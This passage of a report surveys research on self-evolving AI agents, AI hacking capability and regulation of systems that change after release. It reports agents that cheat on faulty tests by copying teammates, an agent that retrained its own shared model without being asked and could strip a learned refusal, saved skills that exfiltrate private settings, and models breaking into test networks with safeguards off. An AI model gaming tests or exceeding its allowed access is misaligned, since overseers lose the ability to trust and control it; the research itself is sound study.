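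The results on tools are weaker evidence that the agents changed. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Across 25 pairs of tasks, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers offered agents outside software containing hidden malicious code, even the best model rejected only 7.3 per cent of it. But the agents were already poor at spotting malicious code before they adopted any tools.

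Simple fixes helped but were not enough. Telling the coding agent to treat memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Telling models to check outside software for safety raised one model's rejection rate from 7.3 to 69 per cent.

### When harmless experience makes an agent less safe

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the possible objection that an agent with more notes simply has a longer prompt, and that long prompts distract models from their safety training. The researchers let agents built on seven models, all with fixed weights, collect experience from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated homes, then gave them harmful requests. On all three tests, all seven models complied more often than before they had this experience. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's compliance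 rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 23 per cent.

As a control, the researchers replaced the experience with padding of the same length in the standing instructions. In this version of the experiment, GPT-4o complied with 51 per cent of the harmful web requests with the experience and 38 per cent with the padding, compared with 37 per cent originally. The other models they checked also stayed close to their original rates with padding, so the content of the notes mattered much more than their length.

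Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more notes made agents less safe, and none of the models recovered as they continued to learn. The notes mostly explained how to get things done. An instruction for lighting a stove is harmless in a recipe, but it also helps an agent that someone has told to start a fire.

In some cases the notes made the agent more capable of harm but no more willing to do it. The agent had already tried to carry out the harmful request without them, but had got the format of its commands wrong, and the notes contained the right one. Such cases made up 39 per cent of the new failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated homes, though usually less for other models and on web tasks.

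When agents also stored examples of refusals, they did less harm but began to refuse harmless requests too.

### Skills that carry over to the next job

Many coding agents now save procedures, called skills, for later use. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four agent frameworks: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. In one example, a user asks the agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the standard set-up. Much later, someone innocently asks for the standard set-up on a new copy of the project, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends out the settings.

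The researchers tried 21 combinations of framework and learning method. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session where all the tasks were harmless. Learning made the agents better at harmless work in 15 combinations, so a company that measured only usefulness would often have approved them.

A filter that checked skills both when agents saved them and when agents used them reduced harm in new sessions from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. It barely affected the agents' usefulness while they were learning.

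### Why a known failure can keep running

Detecting a failure does not necessarily stop it. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly improve programs that check permissions. The first version of one program looks up a user's permission before every protected action. To save time, a model rewrites it to store the result and reuse it until the user's access token gets a new version number. The new program passes every test and uses fewer resources.

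The service then changes its rules to let a manager withdraw permission without changing the version number. The faster program keeps acting on the withdrawn permission, while the original still works. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol improved, 22 became unsafe after such a change. Programs improved by Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often blocked work they should have allowed, and those improved by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

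The unsafe programs could then survive for reasons unrelated to how well the models wrote code. Some systems keep an archive of past programs and run the one with the best score. In 22 of 48 such archives, an unsafe program stayed on top because its score came from the old tests, even though all 22 also held a correct program. Recalculating the scores put a program that passed the main set of tests on top in all 48. Separate tests still found three unsafe programs after further rounds of improvement.

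A bad rule for handling rejected updates can also leave a system failing. Many systems keep the current program by default when its proposed replacements fail, even if the current program fails too. The researchers compared this rule with going back to the original program. In 14 cases where the current program and its proposed replacements had all failed, going back restored safety every time, while keeping the current program never did. Going back to an old version works only if someone first checks it against the new rules. In the main experiment, systems that included this check ended with correct programs and still saved more than 43 per cent of running costs, not counting the cost of the tests.

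This is good evidence for the view that ordinary software carries the same risks. The programs were readable code, and they failed much as Ariane 5's guidance software did, by relying on an assumption that used to be true. A human programmer might well have taken the same shortcut. But an automatic system can make many such changes without anyone recording what each one assumes.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

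An agent can also learn from other agents, without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all with fixed weights. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. They were instructed not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete.

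When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier work. When the file showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it showed only honest work.

Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission to cheat. When lone agents read an extra sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty file cheated. But permission doesn't fully explain the cheating, because many agents copied cheats even when they were marked as rejected. The file also gave them a method that worked on a test they could not pass honestly.

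The habit weakened outside the conversation. On a new problem in the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

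Warnings from honest teammates also helped when they came early enough. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. In another, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning because the system had already accepted the cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites an experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Still, anyone who had tested the OpenAI model only outside a team would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in one.

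### Agents that alter their own weights

In all these experiments, people had decided in advance what the agent could change. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the security research company Irregular, describes a coding agent that retrained its own model without being told to train anything. The same model also ran an application that the agent maintained. Irregular told the agent that the application was giving users wrong answers and asked it to fix this. In response, the agent retrained the shared model and put the new version into service, which meant that future copies of the agent would use it too.

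The experimenters had given the agent access to the weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model. Agents were less likely to choose retraining when they could make an obvious fix in the application's code, and they proposed retraining more reliably than they completed it. So this is a risk mainly for organisations that run their own models and give an agent all of that access. Irregular also showed that an agent that retrained a shared model could remove a refusal the model had learned, which affected every service that used it.

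Fan, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model can improve its weights without ordinary training. They gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and its marked answers to practice problems, and let it run itself a limited number of times. The model worked out what was going wrong and wrote new values for some of the weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points.

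The edits were meant to reduce how often the model ran out of space before finishing its answer. On one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times. The improvement is therefore closer to a repair than to new mathematical knowledge. The gains also didn't build on each other, because each session started from the original weights.

Smaller versions did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion damaged themselves. The 9-billion model's accuracy fell from 47.5 per cent to zero, and it submitted the edit anyway. The largest model, by contrast, withdrew its edit five times in the first eight sessions that included a final check on unseen practice problems. Fan and colleagues see this as a step towards systems that keep improving themselves. The results also suggest that being able to judge an edit matters as much as being able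 to make one.

### From the laboratory to products

The experiments on retraining apply to few current products. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that the weights of models in use remain largely fixed. Cursor is an exception, but it tests each checkpoint and can add safety training, and the Absolute-Zero method included neither step. When Shao and colleagues gave one of the Absolute-Zero models a short round of safety training, it regained about 70 per cent of what it had lost on one test.

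The findings on memory and skills are more relevant, because agents that save notes are already in ordinary use. Mao and colleagues used four real agent frameworks, but they ran them all on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so they did not test Claude Code or Codex with their makers' own models. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, and the researchers chose types of task they knew could go wrong. A company therefore cannot use a figure such as 21.3 per cent to estimate how often its own customers would come to harm.

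The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size. Different teams, using different models and kinds of task, found that saved experience weakened safety, and Zhao and colleagues found this even when all the experience was harmless. Their explanation is that notes about getting work done encourage an agent to act, which should apply to any product that saves such notes. Newer models may resist the effect better, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments.

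Chen and colleagues found little research on whether a repair to an agent lasts once the agent starts learning again. Deleting a bad note, for example, may not be enough, because the agent may have already used it to write other notes or a skill.

The best public evidence from a product that learns from live users is still Cursor's, which covers cheating but not refusals. If Cursor has kept its old checkpoints, it could test one from each week of the past year on the same few thousand harmful requests and count how many each refused.

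## Do surprises in ability lead to large harm?

A dangerous ability can appear before there is a safeguard against it and still cause little damage. For the harm to be large, someone has to use the ability against targets that can't withstand it and cause more damage than the victims can quickly repair. Hacking is the best case for checking whether this happens, because testers have measured models' hacking ability for several years and others track real attacks.

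### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended. A full attack on it has 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

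Because the attack has 32 steps, a small improvement on each step can double the overall success rate. If one failure ends the attack, raising the success rate per step from about 96 to 98 per cent would be enough.

The Institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, at a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

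Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, but that makes little difference to an attacker who can try again. The conditions of the test matter more. The Institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show what someone could do with a stolen copy or after fully bypassing the safeguards. No security team was watching the network. A real company would have had many hours to notice a typical attack, though some companies would have missed it. A setup error also gave the models extra access, which made the network easier to attack than its designers intended.

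For these reasons, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the test does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to dismiss, because the Institute turned off that model's safeguards too.

### Did earlier trends point to this?

Forecasters had good reason to expect AI models to get better at hacking. The policy institute IAPS notes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that models already had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that Opus 4.6 was a notable advance in February 2026.

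The timing was harder to predict. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared new models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview appeared in April, about seven months earlier than the trend implied for a model that good, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

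Most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws, since earlier models were already good at that. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, used Mythos Preview to check their code, it found one minor flaw. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes a person who said that Mythos could find more with weaker instructions than earlier models could. If so, part of the danger is that less skilled people can do the same work.

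Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed. But he thinks developers' renewed ability to make models larger was effectively a break. A forecaster who knew the model would be larger would therefore have been less surprised than one who looked only at release dates.

The Zero Energy result surprised the AI Security Institute, which had built the test. Its head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer. He wrote this after the result, but the Institute had spent five months building the network, which suggests it did not expect models to solve it straight away.

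Other tests of the same two models show a less abrupt change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports an evaluation by the security research company Irregular and OpenAI, found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges (15 per cent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent). On Zero Energy, the rise was from none to all. Whether a model breaks into a single network is a poor measure of how fast the underlying skill is growing, although a victim would care about the break-in.

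### How developers responded

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a small group of companies access to the model and up to $100 million in credits, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic says the project has found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Some of these were found because more people were looking, and a fix protects only the users who install it.

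In June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for selected defenders and Fable 5 for the public. It soon suspended access to both after US authorities raised national security concerns, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI speeds cybercrime by exposing flaws, and other cybersecurity news* (2026). One concern was that users might bypass the safeguards. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

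OpenAI put more effort into safeguards. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. At Astra's rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it flags as high risk. An attacker who made ten attempts could therefore lose the account.

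A developer could also try to limit the ability itself by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This would probably work only partly, because Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general progress in coding and reasoning. A developer can't undo much of that progress without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

Restricted release works only until someone else publishes the weights of a comparable model. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed on Chrome. GLM 5.3 may not be as capable as Mythos Preview, but the experiment suggests that restricted release gave defenders months of extra time rather than years.

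### Have attacks increased?

Epoch AI and Ipsos polled US adults in June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, and again in September. They found no detectable rise in the share experiencing cyber incidents, Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*. This is evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on the public.

The polling can't rule out a smaller rise. If each poll asked 1,000 people and 10 per cent reported an incident in June, a rise to 12 per cent would mean a fifth more victims, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. Polls of individuals also miss most attacks on companies and governments. In addition, fewer people could misuse Fable 5 because it was suspended.

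Data on companies are hard to interpret for a different reason. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, cites Verizon's annual study of more than 22,000 data breaches. Software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31 per cent of breaches against 13 per cent. But these shares don't show whether the total number of breaches rose or fell. The study also came out too early to reveal much about the effects of Mythos.

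The journalist Alexander Martin has reported a series of assessments by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). On 3 November, the NCSC's head warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

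So the effect on real attacks had probably begun by late 2026, some months after the jump in test results. The size of the effect is unclear, because the agency gave no count in that statement and some criminals may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. None of the weaknesses the criminals exploited were new. Many used cheap models with public weights or bought illegal access to commercial ones.

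Better hacking ability could also cause harm even if no one attacks. Organisations now have many more fixes to install, and a faulty update can crash the computers it is meant to protect, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's impact to lag behind its abilities, because a new ability affects the world only after people build products with it and organisations change how they work. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and reorganised work around them. Organisations are slowest to adopt new AI abilities where mistakes are dangerous.

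They also think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a user who is selling something from one who is trying to steal a password, but an email filter or a bank's fraud checks can still stop the theft. In computer security, defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws first. On this view, a surprising ability discovered in a laboratory is not an emergency, because many ordinary obstacles outside the laboratory can still prevent harm.

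The evidence on hacking supports much of this. Attacks did not surge when Mythos Preview appeared, and the attackers who used AI exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

But slow adoption can also work against defenders. A hospital has to test an update before installing it on machines that patients depend on, while a criminal can try a new model the day it comes out. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attacks to grow because he thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples are of businesses adopting technology for useful work. Their argument is weaker for attackers, who need only one success and don't care what else they break.

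The NCSC also took the Zero Energy result seriously, calling it *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026) and saying that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This is consistent with ordinary defences working, provided that organisations put them in place.

### Harms too rare to show a trend

People who worry about catastrophe reply that the worst harms may not show up in the statistics beforehand. If a disaster is rare and irreversible, the record looks reassuring until it happens. CrowdStrike's mismatched rule did no harm for about five months before it crashed millions of computers in a day, so a risk estimate based on those months would have been zero.

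A short period without a rare event is weak evidence about how often such events happen. If AI-assisted catastrophes happened at random, once a year on average, there would still be about an even chance of seeing none in the eight months between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and early December. At the usual 95% confidence level, eight months without a catastrophe would rule out only average rates above about 4.5 a year.

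This reply is right about rare events, but it applies less well to hacking than to some other dangers. Cyberattacks vary widely in size, and if AI made huge ones much more likely, it would probably make medium-sized ones more common too, so those are worth counting. Victims can also rebuild most computer systems, though they can't make leaked information secret again. An engineered disease could spread worldwide after one release, with no series of smaller outbreaks beforehand. A record of little harm from hacking would therefore give little reassurance about engineered diseases.

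The reply also has a weakness. If a disaster counts as evidence of the danger but quiet years never count as evidence against it, no record of attacks could show that the worry was exaggerated. Both sides need measurements whose results would differ depending on who is right.

### Data that could tell the two views apart

One such measurement would compare, for each serious flaw, how long attackers take to exploit it after a fix becomes public with how long most users take to install the fix. Suppose both take 30 days now. If attackers get down to two days while users still need 30, ordinary defences are failing, even if few victims have reported losses yet. If AI helps users install fixes in a day, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation looks much more plausible.

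Data on losses sorted by size would also help. If losses of every size grow slowly while models improve quickly, something other than ability is limiting the damage. If the largest losses grow much faster than the rest, the change might not show up in an average for years. The data would have to separate attacks that AI made possible from those in which it only saved the attacker time.

For the rarest harms, near misses are more informative than disasters because there are more of them. If one in 50 serious break-ins at power companies led to a blackout, counting break-ins would give investigators 50 times as many events to study. They would also need to record why each break-in stopped. Security staff may usually have caught the intruder, which would show that the defences work, or intruders may usually have had control and chosen not to use it, in which case the lack of blackouts would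 reflect their motives more than anyone's safety.

Laboratories could help answer this by repeating the Zero Energy test with a security team on duty. The AI Security Institute said in April that it planned to test models on networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. If GPT-6.2 Astra went from always succeeding to nearly always failing, ordinary defences would explain much of the gap between ability and harm. If it still got in, the gap would depend mainly on the model's safeguards and on how few people wanted to use it for attacks.

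## Can testing and regulation keep up with a system that changes?

Medical regulators faced this problem early. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and had authorised about 1,450 by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency's rules are designed for devices that stay largely the same once they are on sale. Those rules suit most hardware, but a company that sells software for reading scans will want to retrain it as more scans come in.

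### Locked and adaptive devices

A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input, while an adaptive one keeps learning from new patients' data. In April 2019 the FDA proposed a way to regulate devices that change. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) replied in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* that the choice between locked and adaptive misses the main risks, because a locked algorithm can go wrong when the hospital using it changes.

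One such risk is covariate shift, in which the inputs change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients. Another is concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, a blood result that once predicted death may stop doing so after a new drug arrives. Ariane 5's guidance software failed in a similar way, because the rocket had changed but the code hardly had. Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine* reports that Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on planning for future changes to the algorithm.

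Software can detect some of these changes. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a score for how much a batch of patients differs from a reference group at one hospital. With batches of 500 patients, the score flagged every batch from a second hospital and none from the first, but it was much less reliable with batches of 25. It also uses only the inputs, so it can't detect concept drift, because that requires knowing what happened to the patients.

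The FDA's database of adverse events does little to reveal a slow decline in accuracy, because hospitals and manufacturers report distinct events such as injuries. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on 823 AI devices, in which Babic and others judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

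1. a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make;
2. a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including the results a new version must achieve;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will limit the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new application. A significant change that isn't on the list, or that departs from the protocol, will probably need a new application.

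*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, retrained it under such a plan. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy people it classifies correctly). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the maker had to confirm that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

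Few makers of AI devices have adopted predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Use is growing in radiology, where 34 AI devices had a plan by April 2026, and 22 of those were cleared in 2025. But according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, the public summaries of these plans do not describe continuous monitoring or specify how much drift would lead to retraining. The summaries therefore omit what Babic and colleagues had asked for, although the confidential plans may contain it.

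Few, if any, medical devices keep learning while doctors use them. Afdideh and colleagues say that marketed devices are "generally locked". A change control plan lets a maker replace one locked version with another, but it is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

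China's regulator does not allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. When a maker retrains a device on new data, the regulator treats the update as major if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance. A maker that tests on fewer patients is therefore less likely to find that its update is major. If it tests each version on a separate group of 100 patients, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 84 per cent is not significant, but with groups of 10,000, a fall from 90 to 89 per cent is.

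Change control plans suit a device with one job, because its maker can list the ways it is likely to improve and measure each one. Nobody could have listed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill as a planned change. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA does not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, so the method has not yet been tested on general-purpose models in medicine.

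### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning it may keep learning. The word "may" makes this optional, so the Act also covers frozen models.

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including many medical devices and the systems that employers use to choose staff. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a program may warn doctors that certain patients are likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctors treat those patients early, and many never develop it. If the program then learns from their records, it may start to rate similar patients as low-risk and stop giving the warning.

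Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after any "substantial modification". Changes to a learning system do not count if the developer defined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documents. This resembles the FDA's plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A company that wrote "retraining on new patients" could not be sure that was enough. Afdideh and colleagues add that no EU law yet sets up an equivalent of the American procedure.

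The Act became law in August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving those two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

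The Commission has also issued guidelines on companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. As a rough test, a company takes on a developer's duties for its modification if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This threshold makes sense for catching large new models, but it is a poor measure of danger, because Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on only ten examples.

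### When a developer has to look again

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law leaves the largest developers to explain, in their published safety frameworks, how they decide that a modification is substantial. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53, but developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

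Wilf-Townsend thinks compute thresholds will work less well if models start learning from their users. Training compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, and a worse one if the model keeps gaining abilities after release. There might also be as many different models as there are users, and regulators would struggle to tell which deserved attention.

The companies' frameworks mostly call for new tests when a model becomes more capable. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment once a model's gains in risky fields were equivalent to those from four times the compute, or once six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. The February 2026 version relies more on risk reports every three to six months, with further analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models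 and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also calls for another look if a change in how people can use a model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, makes the old reports out of date. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a further assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

A developer can't know that an update brought an unexpected gain until it tests the update. But it can run cheap automatic tests on every version and save the expensive ones for versions that score higher. This works for abilities that the cheap tests measure.

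These triggers are also worse at detecting changes in behaviour than changes in ability. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model more flattering but not notably more capable, so a capability trigger would not have led to a closer look. A time-based trigger would eventually catch slow changes of either kind. But if a developer updates a model every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, the model would go through nearly 900 versions in six months.

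### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt an attacker might write. The agency said the proof supports replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts with a policy that forbids certain prompts. The policy forbids infinitely many, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. Vassilev then imagines a program that checks proofs of statements about the prompts, and looks for a true statement that the program can never confirm.

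He finds one by adapting a 1974 result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A short program can print some very long texts, such as the word "yes" a billion times, but other texts need a program at least nearly as long as the text itself. A program can go through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, looking for a proof that some prompt *x* can't be printed by any program of *n* bits or fewer. When it finds one, it prints *x* and stops.

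This search program is short because the only part that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down, or 30 bits when *n* is a billion. If the search ever succeeded, a program of far fewer than *n* bits would print *x*, which contradicts the proof it had just found. So a reliable checker can never confirm such a statement, even though the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

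Vassilev's argument doesn't support its conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy. The fact the checker can't prove is about how long a program has to be to print a prompt, but a guardrail has to detect whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose a request for bomb-making instructions is followed by a million random letters. Almost certainly no short program prints this prompt. The checker couldn't prove that, but a simple filter could still block the prompt based on its first sentence. A guardrail that refused every prompt would also let no attack through, and although it would be useless, the proof doesn't assume that guardrails are useful.

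A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length, but it has the same gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, so the theorem holds simply because a reliable checker never confirms a false statement.

The proof also has nothing to do with learning. Its policy is fixed, and the argument would apply equally to a frozen model.

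NIST's practical advice is sound for other reasons. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, and users have kept finding ways round the safeguards of real models. NIST recommends that teams constantly search for new attacks, developers update guardrails against them, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than attackers have. But each new guardrail is an update that needs testing, just as CrowdStrike's update did.

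### Who pays when use changes the model?

Wilf-Townsend describes a case that no court has faced yet. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance business, and an insurance agent uses it every day. The model learns from this use and begins to discriminate illegally against clients, although the agent never intended it to.

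The agent's use of the tool caused the change, but the agent is probably the party least able to notice or prevent it. The original developer knows the most about models and had done its job. The software company chose to sell a general tool to an industry with particular legal risks, and it may know less about the model than the developer does and less about the clients than the agent does.

The companies that build the most capable models currently know the most about them, so they are a natural target for regulation. Wilf-Townsend argues that if models learn in use, some control passes to people who can't run safety tests. Several writers have proposed regulating developers' practices as a whole instead of individual models. This approach would also be weaker if models learn in use, because important changes would happen after the developer had finished its work. Someone who deliberately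 retrains a model to break the law is an easier case, though even then that person may be hard to find or too poor to pay damages.

Who should be responsible for testing depends largely on where the learning happens. If the developer hosts every customer's copy on its own servers, it can test them all and limit what they learn, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for both. But monitoring each customer's copy raises privacy problems. If the agent's copy runs on a computer in the agent's office, the developer may never see it again. The software company is then the last expert to handle the model, so there is a good case for making it offer regular checks as part of the product.

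A court would also need a saved copy of the model from each time it changed hands. Without these, nobody could show whether the bias came from the developer, the software company or the agent. Irregular's coding agent, which retrained a shared model when told only to fix wrong answers, raises the same problem with one more possible culprit. The organisation that gave the agent access to the weights looks most responsible here, because it could easily have withheld that access.

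### Limits on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several remedies for systems that learn in use, but says none is fully developed. One is to require that a system stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and to retest it if it moves too far.

The distance has to be measured in behaviour, because small changes to the weights can have large effects. The version the developer compares with also matters. If each update may be 1 percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can lose 10 points without breaking the rule. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device* treats the approval of successive updates as a running series of statistical tests, like those used to check that a new drug is no worse than an existing one.

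Afdideh and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each new version with the same fixed reference. In their simulation, a retrained model detected 70.2 per cent of sepsis cases, above the minimum of 66 per cent. But the first version had detected 72.3 per cent and the system allowed a drop of only 1.5 points, so it sent the new model to a person for review. The researchers had mixed in data from another hospital to cause the drop, and they call their thresholds illustrative.

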